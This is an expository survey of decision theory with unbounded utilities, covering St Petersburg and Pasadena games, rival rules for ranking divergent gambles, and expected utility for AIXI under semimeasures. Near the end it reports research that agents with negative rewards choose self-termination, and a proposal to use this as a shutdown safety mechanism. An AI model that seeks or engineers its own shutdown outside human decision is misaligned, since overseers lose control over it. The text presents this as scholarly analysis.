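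The class of integrable gambles contains every finite mixture of its members, but not every infinite one. It contains a sure prize of 2ⁿ for each n, but not the St Petersburg lottery, which mixes these prizes with probabilities 2⁻ⁿ. Christiano considered the stricter proposal of allowing only finitely many possible outcomes, and objected that parents make choices that affect how their child will act in infinitely many possible situations. This is less of a problem for the class of integrable gambles, which permits infinitely many outcomes as long as the extreme ones are unlikely enough.

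### Representation theorems for unbounded utility

Considering only integrable gambles seems circular if we want to derive utility from preferences, since we need a utility function to check which gambles are integrable. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, avoided this circularity by stating conditions on preferences that hold exactly when every lottery under consideration has a finite expected utility and the agent ranks lotteries by it.

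One of these conditions is a weak form of dominance. If a lottery is certain to yield something at least as good as y, then the lottery is at least as good as y, and similarly for "at most as good". This condition excludes the St Petersburg lottery, but not the agent described earlier that values the fair-coin lottery at 3 instead of 2.

Fishburn therefore adds a truncation condition. If a lottery is better than some finite lottery, then for some x it must still be at least as good as that finite lottery when we condition on its outcome being no better than x. A similar condition covers lotteries that are worse than a finite one. The agent that values the fair-coin lottery at 3 violates this condition. It prefers that lottery to a finite lottery worth 2.5, but for every n, the fair-coin lottery is worth less than 2 given that T is at most n. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological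 Gambles* allows such extra value by adding a separate term for the unbounded part of utility, which can be interpreted as a "bubble in preferences".

*Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) extends Savage's theorem in a similar way. Wakker thinks the main fault in Savage's system is the requirement that the agent rank all acts, rather than P6 or P7, which others had blamed. His theorem requires a ranking only of some set of acts. The set must include every act with finitely many consequences and some capped versions of every other act it contains.

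Most of Savage's postulates remain, some of them only for acts with finitely many consequences, and Wakker adds two conditions. The first is that every act in the set is exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences. This excludes the St Petersburg act, which is better than every such act. The second, truncation-continuity, requires that if an act is better than one with finitely many consequences, then so is some capped version of it. For example, if utility is T, the fair-coin act is worth 2 and is better than a finite act worth 1.9. Capping T at 5 lowers its value only to 1.9375, so the capped act is still better.

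How fast utility can grow depends on which lotteries the agent has to rank. Another theorem by Delbaen and colleagues, which Spinu and Wakker also derive from Fishburn's, makes this precise. Choose a function ψ that is never below 1, and suppose the agent ranks every lottery for which ψ has a finite expected value. Then the absolute value of utility is at most a constant multiple of ψ. Otherwise, for every n, some outcome xₙ would have a utility of absolute value at least 4ⁿψ(xₙ). A lottery that gives each xₙ a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ/ψ(xₙ) would then have a finite expected ψ but no finite expected utility. If ψ is constant, the agent ranks all lotteries and utility must be bounded. If ψ is T, utility can grow in proportion to T, but not to T².

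Richard Kennaway proposes a more permissive revision of Savage's axioms in *Utility need not be bounded*. He starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds others as limits of these, much as one defines an integral. This gives the St Petersburg game infinite utility and excludes games like the Pasadena game, whose value depends on the order of summation. Every system of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's. However, increasing every St Petersburg prize by 1 doesn't improve the game, because its utility is infinite either way. Kennaway accepts that Savage's P2 must fail for such games.

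### Can an agent avoid the excluded acts?

A critic of Kennaway's proposal objects that some people assign a positive probability to being offered a Pasadena game and have preferences about what to do if that happens. Kennaway replies that these games are outside the scope of his theory, that Savage's theory excludes even more, and that one can always ask "yes, but what if?"

This is a reasonable defence of the axioms, but it may not help the agent. An agent can decline a game if it has an alternative with a finite expected utility, but a hypothesis about how the world works can affect the expected utility of every act. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its utility will be (−2)ᵀ whatever it does. Every act then has an undefined expected utility, so the theory can't rank them.

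If the agent's current policy has finite expected utility, its expected utility stays finite after any observation that had positive probability under the agent's prior, provided the agent keeps the same policy. This is because learning that an event A has occurred can increase the expected absolute value of utility by a factor of at most 1/P(A).

An agent that wants to avoid St Petersburg gambles must evaluate whole policies in advance, not just each decision as it arises. Suppose coin tosses first determine T, and the agent then chooses between a prize of 2ᵀ and nothing. Once it knows T, both options have finite utility and the choice is easy. But before the tosses, the plan of always taking the prize is a St Petersburg gamble. The agent would have to rule out this plan even though each choice in it looks obviously right.

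Some limits on the environment do guarantee a finite expectation. For example, T has a finite expected value under every policy if each bit is a 1 with probability at least 0.1, whatever came before. But the agent must be certain of this limit. De Blanc's assumptions rule out such certainty, and under them no policy has a finite expected utility.

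## How can actions be ranked when their expected utilities diverge?

An agent may have to choose even when every available act has an infinite or undefined expected utility. A game that pays 2ᵀ + 1 is clearly better than the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ᵀ, although both have expected utility ∞. It is less clear whether the Pasadena game, which pays (−1)ᵀ⁻¹ × 2ᵀ/T, is better than a sure 0.6. Several rules rank at least some such gambles.

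### Integrating the difference

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) subtracts before it averages. An act g is better than an act h if

∫ [u(g(s)) − u(h(s))] dP(s)

is positive, and worse if it is negative. When both acts have finite expected utilities, this is just the difference between them. For 2ᵀ + 1 and 2ᵀ the integrand is 1 in every state, so the first game is better by 1. Adding 1 to every Pasadena payoff is also an improvement of 1.

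The theory gives no ranking when this integral is undefined. It doesn't rank the Pasadena game against any sure amount, because subtracting a constant from the game still leaves its positive and negative parts with infinite expectations. It also doesn't rank 2ᵀ + 1 against 2ᵀ if the two games use separate coins.

Relative expectation theory also requires the states to have the same probabilities under both acts. In an example from Meacham, a friend is about to toss a coin. If you bet 2 units on tails, the friend will secretly use a coin that lands tails with probability 2/3. If you bet 1 unit, the coin will be fair. The larger bet has expected utility 2/3 and the smaller one 0, but the theory doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to policies that we describe only by their measures on outcomes, because those measures don't specify which outcomes would occur in the same state.

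### Weak expectation

Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation (2008) gives a single gamble a value of its own. Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) defines it by capping the gamble's gains at t and its losses at −t. If the expectation of the capped gamble tends to a limit as t grows, and t × P(|u| > t) tends to zero, that limit is the weak expectation.

For the Pasadena game, t × P(|u| > t) is about 0.12 when t is a thousand and 0.06 when t is a million, and it tends to zero as t grows. The absolute payoffs never decrease as T increases, so raising the cap adds the terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … in their original order, and the capped expected utility tends to ln 2, about 0.693. The Pasadena game is therefore better than a sure 0.6 and worse than a sure 0.7.

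The name refers to the weak law of large numbers. If someone plays the Pasadena game n times, the probability that the average payoff is within any given distance of ln 2 tends to 1 as n grows. A player who pays 0.6 per game will therefore very probably be ahead after enough games. This is a weaker reason to pay 0.6 for a single game than for each of many games. In an endless series of games, the average almost surely doesn't converge, because occasional huge payoffs keep shifting it.

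The St Petersburg game has no weak expectation, since t × P(u > t) stays between 1 and 2 for t ≥ 2. The game with an extra 1 has none either, so Easwaran's rule can't rank the two. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined the two approaches by applying the rule to the difference between acts. This ranks the two games, and it also ranks the Pasadena game against a sure amount.

Paul Bartha's Arroyo game shows how restrictive the second condition is. It pays 2, −3, 4, −5, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …, so it has the same expected-utility series as the Pasadena game. But t × P(|u| > t) tends to 1, so it has no weak expectation. In 2014 Easwaran proposed a more permissive rule, which calculates expected utility without the payoffs larger than t in size and takes the limit as t grows. The rule requires only that this limit, the principal value, exist and shift by b when we add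 b to every payoff. It gives the Arroyo game the value ln 2. According to Meacham, Easwaran remained agnostic about the rule because there was no principled argument for it.

### Sorting the payoffs

Meacham's difference minimizing theory compares acts without matching their states. It sorts the payoffs of each act from lowest to highest and lays them out along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each payoff a width equal to its probability. The St Petersburg game pays 2 on the first half of the interval, 4 on the next quarter, 8 on the next eighth and so on. The same game with 1 added to every payoff pays 3, 5 and 9 on those pieces. Integrating the difference gives 1, whether the games use the same coin or separate ones.

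Matching the payoffs of two acts in sorted order minimizes the total area between them, so the integral is undefined as rarely as possible. When it is undefined, Meacham uses principal values, which again make the Pasadena game better than a sure amount c by ln 2 − c. If the running total never converges but stays above zero, the first act is still better, provided that the tails meet Easwaran's condition. Meacham's example is a game whose payoffs have the same sizes as those of the Pasadena game, but with signs chosen to keep the running total between 1 and 2, so the game is better than a sure payoff of zero.

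Colyvan and Alan Hájek suggested a simpler way to handle separate coins, which is to match states that have equal probabilities. Meacham objects that this fails if the coins have slightly different biases, even though such a small difference should hardly matter. But a slight bias can make an enormous difference under Meacham's own theory. A St Petersburg game with a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.499 is better than one with a fair coin and an extra million units, because the area between the sorted payoffs is infinite.

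Meacham's theory also leaves some surprising comparisons open. Suppose that after the first 1 appears, a separate fair toss decides whether you win or lose 2ᵀ. Every symmetric cut-off gives this gamble the value 0, but if we add 1 to all its payoffs, the truncated expectation keeps moving between about 1/2 and 1 as the cut-off grows. The original gamble therefore has no stable value, so the theory doesn't rank it against doing nothing, or even above a sure loss of a million.

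### Three gambles with the same distribution

Let X be the St Petersburg payoff, X′ the payoff after flipping the first bit, and Z the payoff computed from the second bit on. All three have the same distribution under the fair-coin measure. For example:

| Sequence begins | X | X′ | Z | X + X′ − 2Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1001 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 0001 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

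The last column is always 2 because either the original sequence or the flipped one begins with 1 and pays 2. The other begins with 0, so its first 1 comes one place later than in the count for Z, and it pays 2Z. Hence X + X′ = 2 + 2Z whenever the payoffs are finite, which they are on every sequence except 000… and 1000…, and these two have probability zero.

Suppose you hold two tickets that each pay Z, and you can exchange one for X and the other for X′. If equally distributed gambles are equally good, neither exchange should make you better or worse off. But together the two exchanges give you 2 extra units for certain.

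Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane generalized this example into a theorem in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They extended de Finetti's theory, in which an agent names a price at which it would buy or sell each gamble. Prices are coherent if no finite set of trades guarantees a loss. For some gambles, including the St Petersburg game, the price must be infinite, meaning the agent would buy at any finite price. One gamble is better than another if the price of the difference is positive. In the example, the prices of X − Z and X′ − Z must add up to 2, so they can't both be zero. The theorem gives similar examples for many biased coins, and a corollary extends it to every distribution with a sufficiently heavy tail.

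A related argument fixes the price of T, whose expectation is finite, if equally distributed gambles must have the same price. Let T′ be the position of the first 1 when the first bit is flipped, and S its position when counting starts at the second bit. These have the same distribution as T, and T + T′ − S = 2. If all three have the same finite price v, then v + v − v = 2, so v equals the expectation, 2. De Finetti's coherence alone would allow a higher price. The agent from the previous section that valued T at 3 can therefore stay coherent only by pricing some equally distributed gambles differently.

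The conflict does not refute relative expectation theory as Colyvan stated it. The theory doesn't rank X and Z, because the positive and negative parts of X − Z both have infinite expectation. The theory also can't rank one of two equally distributed gambles above the other by a finite amount. If we cap both gambles at t and −t, their difference has expectation 0 for every t, and the expectation stays 0 in the limit whenever the uncapped difference is integrable.

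The conflict arises for a stronger principle that Goodsell (2023) calls Addition Invariance in *Unbounded Utility*. It makes X at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y is at least as good as 0, even when X − Y has no expectation. Together with a few weak axioms, it implies Savage's sure-thing principle and relative expectation theory for differences with finitely many values. However, it requires the difference between any two prospects to be a prospect too. You may be able to go swimming or shopping, but there may be no action whose utility is always the sum of the utilities of the two. Goodsell concludes that Addition Invariance probably doesn't justify giving up the equal treatment of equally distributed gambles.

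### Meacham's defence of equal treatment

Meacham also keeps the principle that gambles with the same distribution are equally good. If money is all you care about, only the possible payoffs and their probabilities seem to matter, not the mechanism that generates the payoffs.

The derivation must then contain a false step. Meacham blames the assumption that "neither is better" is a transitive relation. X and Z are equally good, so neither X − Z nor 0 is better than the other, and the same holds for Z − X′ and 0. If the relation were transitive, neither X − Z nor Z − X′ would be better than the other, so their difference, which is always 2, would be no better than 0.

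But "neither is better" can mean either that two gambles have exactly the same value or that there is no fact about which has more. Let X° be X with its payoff reduced from 2 to 1 when the first bit is 1. Then X − Z is better than X° − Z by 1/2, although neither is better or worse than 0. So, on Meacham's view, X − Z has no exact value relative to 0, and we can't add two such comparisons as if they were zeros.

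The defence has a drawback. Suppose you can play the St Petersburg game and then stake the prize on a fair toss, double or nothing. You then end up with 0 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on. This is the original distribution with 0 in place of 2, so accepting the double-or-nothing bet makes the plan worse by 1, even though the bet is fair for each prize you might win.

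Consider two such plans, one that doubles on heads and one that doubles on tails. Their average in every state is the St Petersburg payoff, so the average of two gambles can be better than both. Meacham accepts this and restricts the usual principles about fair bets and averages to finite cases. A separate argument supports the restriction on fair bets. Someone who keeps betting double or nothing almost surely loses everything, so if infinitely many such bets never changed a gamble's value, a sure 1 would be as good as a sure 0.

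### Lexicographic values

Another approach is to give each gamble a list of numbers and compare the first numbers, using later ones only to break ties. A sure amount c could have the value (0, c), the St Petersburg game the value (1, 0), and the same game with an extra 1 the value (1, 1). The St Petersburg game is then better than every sure amount, and the game with the extra 1 is better still. This scheme does not determine a value for the Pasadena game.

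Melvin Hausner and James Wendel proved in 1952 that every complete ranking of lotteries that satisfies ordinary independence can be represented by lexicographic values of some kind. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) proves the previous section's theorem that Countable Independence also requires these values to be bounded.

The values (1, 0) and (1, 1) don't meet this condition, because they allow sure amounts worth 2, 4, 8 and so on. A ranking that does meet it leaves no comparisons open, but it excludes the St Petersburg and Pasadena games, because both need unbounded finite utilities. Russell distinguishes the problem of unbounded finite utilities from that of infinite utilities, as in Pascal's wager, where one outcome outweighs every finite gain at any positive probability. Countable Independence rules out the problem of unbounded finite utilities but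 not that of infinite ones.

### Unbounded utility without the countable principle

Goodsell's "Decision Theory Unbound" (2024), an earlier version of which is a chapter of *Unbounded Utility*, keeps unbounded utility and gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The gambles X and Z show why the two can't both be kept. If Z is 2ⁿ, X is equally likely to be 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, so its expected utility is 2ⁿ + 1. X is therefore better than Z given any value of Z. The principle then implies that X is better overall, even though X and Z have the same distribution.

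Goodsell shows that the contradiction remains even if we assume that equally distributed gambles are equally good only when they have finitely many possible payoffs. Let Y be a St Petersburg payoff from a separate coin, and divide the possibilities according to the larger of X and Y. In each case, X and Y have finitely many possible payoffs and the same distribution, so they are equally good. By the countable principle, X and Y are equally good overall. The same argument applies to Z and Y, so X and Z are equally good, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that X is better.

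Goodsell's theory keeps Savage's finite sure-thing principle and assumes a complete, transitive ranking. It also assumes stochastic dominance, under which one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed each level of utility and more likely to exceed some level. To prove these axioms consistent, Goodsell ranks gambles by their capped expectations when t is large. For some pairs, the order of these expectations keeps changing as t grows, and a free ultrafilter then determines which gamble ranks higher.

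By stochastic dominance, the St Petersburg game with 1 added to every payoff is better than the original, whether the two games use the same coin or separate ones. The axioms don't determine the value of the Pasadena game, because the consistency proof still works if we cap gains and losses at different levels. If the cap on gains rises much faster than the cap on losses, the Pasadena game becomes better than every sure amount.

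The axioms also leave open some comparisons that ordinary expected utility would settle. Capping T always reduces its expectation below 2, so in one ranking that satisfies the axioms, T is slightly worse than a sure 2. Goodsell doesn't think we should simply add expected utility theory as another axiom. Extending it from finitely many outcomes to infinitely many resembles the step from the finite sure-thing principle to the countable one, which has already failed.

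### Shifts, rescalings and negation

Goodsell's 2025 paper adds symmetry principles to these axioms. The ranking of two gambles must stay the same if we add a constant to all their payoffs or multiply them all by the same positive number, and it must reverse if we negate them all. These principles go beyond the fact that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, because they relate gambles with different outcomes rather than renumbering the same outcomes. The original axioms don't imply them.

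They do determine the value of the game A that pays (−2)ᵀ, whose expected utility is undefined. With probability 1/2, A pays −2, and otherwise its payoff has the same distribution as −2A. Suppose A is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so −2A is worse than a sure 1. But then A is worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This is a contradiction, and assuming that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar one. Since the ranking is complete, A is worth exactly −1/2.

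Symmetry under negation is enough to show that the gamble that wins or loses 2ᵀ is exactly as good as 0. The gamble has the same distribution as its negative, so if it were better than 0 it would also be worse than 0. However, the symmetries don't imply that doubling every payoff always doubles a gamble's value. The St Petersburg game pays either 2 or the prize of a doubled game, with equal probability, so if the game were worth v and the doubled game 2v, then v would equal 1 + v.

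For the Pasadena game, Goodsell adds a continuity axiom. The axiom applies when a sequence of gambles X₁, X₂, … approaches a gamble X, meaning that the expected absolute difference between Xₙ and X tends to zero. If every Xₙ is at least as good as a gamble Y, then so is X. Given the other axioms and the symmetries, the continuity axiom is equivalent to relative expectation theory.

The proof first increases the losses in the Pasadena game, so that the payoffs become 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3, 32/5, −64/5 and so on. By relative expectation, this lowers the game's value by (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = ln 2. The proof must then show that the new game is worth 0.

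Let Q be the payoff conditional on a gain. Gains have total probability 2/3, and each loss is −2 times the gain before it, so the new game is a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of −2Q. These cancel if an even chance of 2Q or 0 is as good as Q. A one-in-four chance of 4Q, and otherwise 0, is as good as Q, because the relative expectation is zero. If an even chance of 2Q were better than Q, then by rescaling, a one-in-four chance of 4Q would be better still, contradicting this equivalence. The same argument shows that it isn't worse.

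The rules therefore give these results:

| Rule | 2ᵀ + 1 against 2ᵀ, separate coins | Value of the Pasadena game | Value of (−2)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation | no ranking | none | none |
| Weak expectation | no ranking | ln 2 | none |
| Difference minimizing | 2ᵀ + 1 is better | ln 2 | none |
| Goodsell's original axioms | 2ᵀ + 1 is better | undetermined | undetermined |
| With symmetries and continuity | 2ᵀ + 1 is better | ln 2 | −1/2 |

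Goodsell proves that the axioms are consistent together by extending an incomplete ranking until every pair is comparable. The extension uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, so the proof doesn't produce a complete ranking that an agent could compute. Goodsell conjectures that the axioms also imply Easwaran's weak expectation rule or his principal value rule in general, but so far no one has proved either implication.

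## What if the hypotheses leave some probability unassigned?

The priors over all computable hypotheses are semimeasures. They satisfy only p(x) ≥ p(x0) + p(x1) for every finite string x, so some of the probability of x may be assigned to neither x0 nor x1. To define expected utility under a semimeasure, we have to decide what the missing probability means, and our choice can change which policy is best.

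### Why universal priors lose probability

Solomonoff's prior comes from a machine that reads input bits one at a time and prints output bits that it can't later change. If the input bits are fair coin tosses, the prior probability of a finite binary string x is the chance that the output begins with x. The definition in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) allows the output to be finite, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 can sum to less than the probability of x. Suppose that for some tosses, with total probability 1/8, the machine prints 01 and then runs forever without printing another bit. These tosses add 1/8 to the probability of 01 but nothing to the probability of 010 or 011.

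We can't simply remove the programs that stop printing, because an algorithm that identified all of them could solve the halting problem. Changing the hypotheses wouldn't help either if the prior must still be lower semicomputable and give positive probability to every computable sequence. Suppose such a prior p loses no probability. The probabilities of all strings of length n then add up to 1, so for any string x of that length, lower bounds on the probabilities of the other strings give an upper bound on p(x). An algorithm can therefore calculate p(x) to any accuracy, and can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit whose conditional probability is below 2/3. The first n bits of this sequence have probability below (2/3)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the sequence has probability zero. But the sequence is computable, so p must give it positive probability, a contradiction.

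Sterkenburg (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026) traces this argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The argument doesn't apply to semimeasures, because if an unknown amount of probability is missing, lower bounds on the other strings' probabilities no longer give an upper bound on p(x).

We can still define a prior that leaves out every program with finite output, even if we can't compute it. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that, for some universal machines, this filtered prior isn't even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some algorithm's guesses converge to it, even if they go up and down on the way. A program prints forever only if, for every n, there is a time when it prints its nth bit. No algorithm can settle all questions of this form, even if it may revise its guesses.

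### AIXI's value function

AIXI's prior has the same problem, because it includes environments that stop producing percepts, each of which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI's planning implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and collecting rewards, so it needs no separate rule for exploring.

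Let ν(h) be the probability that the interaction begins with the finite history h under a given policy. Let γₜ be the discount weight of step t, and r(h) the last reward in h. The value of the policy is

V = the sum of γₜ × r(h) × ν(h) over all t and all histories h of length t.

If the environment stops, this formula still counts every reward the agent received before then. But Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in histories that never end, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*. In their example, one action yields a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while the other yields a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original definition gives the reward of 1 no value, so the agent chooses the tiny one.

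### Turning a semimeasure into a measure

To give AIXI general utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter first prove an extension theorem. Let ν be a semimeasure on finite strings with ν = 1 for the empty string. There is exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite sequences together such that ν(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. The probability that the sequence is exactly x, and ends there, is the loss at x:

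P(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1).

We can derive this from the extension theorem for ordinary measures by adding a third symbol, "stop". After a string x, the next symbol is a 0, a 1 or a stop, and stop gets the missing probability P(x). Once a stop appears, every later symbol is also a stop. The probabilities of the three continuations add up to ν(x), so they determine a unique measure on infinite sequences of three symbols. In this space, the finite sequence x is represented by x followed by stops forever.

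In Wyeth and Hutter's first example, the empty string has probability 1 and each nonempty string of length n has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The strings 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4, so half the probability is lost before the first bit. No more is lost after that. Under P, the sequence is empty with probability 1/2 and is otherwise an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses.

### Death or ignorance

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's probability of dying. If the environment produces no percept, the agent can't take another action, since its policy needs a history that ends in a percept. They prove that dying has the same effect on AIXI's value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

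The death reading keeps expected utility within ordinary probability theory. We assign utilities to finite sequences as well as infinite ones, and integrate with respect to P. A best policy still exists if this utility function is continuous. Continuity now also requires that, for any infinite history, the utility of ending after n steps approaches the utility of the full history as n grows.

An agent that treats the unassigned probability as its chance of dying will come to underestimate the danger. Suppose it gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other ends with probability 1/2 at each step. After the agent survives ten steps, it considers the safe environment 1,024 times as probable as the dangerous one. It can observe only histories in which it is still alive, so no observation can favor the dangerous environment. Martin and colleagues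 prove that AIXI's estimated probability of dying at the next step tends to zero along its actual history, even if the environment is risky. But if AIXI avoids a cliff, it may always believe that jumping would be fatal, because it never survives a jump.

It is less clear that the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program may stop printing because it is stuck in a calculation, which is hardly evidence that the agent is about to die. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that getting stuck and dying tend to coincide. Sterkenburg objects that binary sequences are supposed to be able to encode anything, so the sequence itself could encode the end of the universe. For example, a special string followed by zeros forever could mean that the agent has died. Programs that get stuck would still leave some probability missing, but that probability would no longer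 have to represent death.

Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability represents ignorance instead. On this reading the sequence never ends, but the agent has no idea how the probability P(x) is distributed over the continuations of x. The semimeasure therefore corresponds to a whole set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing the losses. In the example where half is lost at the start, the set contains every average

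½ × fair coin + ½ × q,

where q can be any probability measure on Cantor space.

### The Choquet integral

The level formula for expected utility carries over to semimeasures once we know how much probability is certain to lie in each set S of infinite sequences. This is

ν(S) = P(S) + the sum of P(x) over all finite strings x with [x] inside S.

The loss at x counts towards S only if every continuation of x belongs to S. If we split S into disjoint parts, their weights may add up to less than ν(S), because a cylinder may lie inside S but not inside any single part. For example, if half the probability is lost at the start and the rest follows a fair coin, ν(S) is half the fair-coin probability of S, except that the whole space has weight 1.

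For a measurable utility function u that is never negative, the Choquet integral is

C(u) = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

If u also takes negative values, we subtract the integral of 1 − ν(u ≥ b) over b < 0. When ν is an ordinary probability measure, C(u) is the expected utility.

Let m(x) again be the greatest lower bound of u on the sequences that begin with x. The cylinder [x] lies inside the set where u ≥ b exactly when m(x) ≥ b. So as b rises from 0, the loss at x counts until b reaches m(x), and contributes P(x)m(x) to the integral. The probability on infinite sequences contributes its usual expectation, and so

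C(u) = ∫ u dP over the infinite sequences + the sum of P(x)m(x) over all finite strings x.

C(u) is the worst-case expected utility over all compatible measures. A measure p is compatible with ν if p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every Borel set S. Such a p gives every set where u ≥ b at least as much weight as ν does, so by the level formula its expected utility is at least C(u). Conversely, we can choose a continuation of each x whose utility is as close to m(x) as we like and put all of P(x) on it. This gives a compatible measure whose expected utility is as close to C(u) as we like. If u is continuous, some continuation of x has utility exactly m(x), so a compatible measure attains the worst case.

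A single sequence can greatly affect the worst case. Suppose utility is 0 on the all-zero sequence and 1 on every other sequence. Under the fair-coin measure, the expected utility is 1. If half of that probability is lost at the start, the Choquet integral of the utility is 1/2, because all the missing probability could lie on the all-zero sequence.

### Half the probability lost at the start

Let utility be the discounted sum of bits f, which ranges from 0 on the all-zero sequence to 1 on the all-one sequence. The assigned half of the probability follows a fair coin and contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the worst case, the unassigned half lies on the all-zero sequence and contributes nothing, so the Choquet integral is 1/4. The level formula gives the same answer, since ν(f ≥ b) = (1 − b)/2 for b between 0 and 1. In the best case, the unassigned half lies on the all-one sequence and adds 1/2,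 for a total of 3/4.

We could also rescale the probabilities so that no probability is missing. Solomonoff's normalization does this one bit at a time, dividing the probability of each continuation by the sum of the two. In this example, the result is a fair coin, so f has expected utility 1/2.

On the death reading, the expected utility is 1/4 + d/2, where d is the utility of the empty sequence. This equals the worst case for d = 0, the normalized value for d = 1/2 and the best case for d = 1. The Choquet integral is therefore the expected utility of an agent for whom death is exactly as bad as the worst possible continuation. An agent can also regard death as better or worse than that, and no Choquet integral represents such preferences.

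Under the ignorance reading, expected utility is not additive. The gamble 1 − f has a Choquet integral of 1/4, the same as f, because its worst case puts the missing half of the probability on the sequence of all ones. But f and 1 − f sum to 1 on every sequence, so the Choquet integral of their sum is 1, while their separate integrals add up to only 1/2.

### The perilous environment

The choice of reading can also reverse a preference between policies. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at every step and the reward equals the action's number, but after action 2 the environment stops with probability 1/2 before it delivers the reward. The discount weight of step t is 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.

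The safe policy, which always chooses action 1, loses no probability and has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 on either reading. The risky policy, which always chooses action 2, receives its tth reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If nothing has value after termination, its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

An agent that maximizes AIXI's value therefore prefers the safe policy.

For the Choquet integral, we need the worst way for the history to continue after the percepts stop. The only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. At step t the risky policy then receives 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and 1 otherwise, which is 1 + 2⁻ᵗ on average. Multiplying by the discount weights and adding up gives

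(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

The agent now prefers the risky policy, because its outcome can't be worse than a reward of 1 at every step, which is all the safe policy offers.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only histories that never end count | 1 | 0 |
| Termination ends all reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 |
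| Solomonoff's normalization | 1 | 2 |

The Choquet integral depends on which rewards we list as possible. If the lowest possible reward is c instead of 1, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2c/3, which beats the safe policy only if c is above 1/2. Adding a reward of 0 to the list would reduce the risky policy's value to 2/3 and reverse the preference again, even if the perilous environment never gave that reward.

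If the list of possible rewards includes 0, the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general for discount weights with a finite total and a finite set of possible rewards that contains 0 and no negative numbers. The worst continuation of any history then gives a reward of 0 at every step, so it adds nothing to the rewards already received.

Negative rewards show how the two values differ. Suppose we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. Under ordinary expected utility, subtracting a constant from every reward never changes a preference if the interaction can't end. But termination still counts as 0 in AIXI's value, which is now better than any reward. The safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards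 are bounded and negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. If rewards are bounded and never negative, it avoids such actions as long as some alternative has positive value. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety mechanism by leading an agent to shut itself down once it is capable enough, though they add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

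The Choquet integral doesn't have this sensitivity. The worst reward after termination falls by 3 along with the others, so the two policies' values fall from 1 and 4/3 to −2 and −5/3, and the preference stays the same.

### Which values can an algorithm approximate?

For a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, an algorithm has only lower bounds on ν(h), which improve over time. It can turn these into lower bounds on a sum of terms like γₜ × r(h) × ν(h) if no reward is negative. If a reward r(h) is negative, this fails because a lower bound on ν(h) gives an upper bound on the term.

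For example, suppose an environment runs some program and delivers its first percept only if the program halts. The first reward has discount weight 1/2, and all later rewards are 0. If the first reward is 1, AIXI's value is 1/2 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm can approximate this value from below by answering 0 until the program halts and 1/2 afterwards. If the first reward is −1, the value is −1/2 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that approximated this value from below would eventually exceed −1/2 if the program never halts and would never exceed it if the program halts, so it could be used to solve the halting problem.

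The Choquet integral avoids this problem. Write x⁻ for the string x without its last symbol. If u is continuous, we can rearrange the earlier formula as

C(u) = m(empty string) + the sum of ν(x) × (m(x) − m(x⁻)) over all non-empty strings x.

The guaranteed utility m never falls as the string gets longer, so no coefficient in this sum is negative, even if some rewards are. In the example with a reward of −1, suppose that −1 is the lowest possible reward and the discount weights add up to 1. The algorithm can then output −1 until the program halts and −1/2 afterwards. These outputs correctly approximate the Choquet integral from below, but the Choquet integral differs from AIXI's value, since it is higher if the program halts, whereas AIXI's value is higher if the program doesn't halt.

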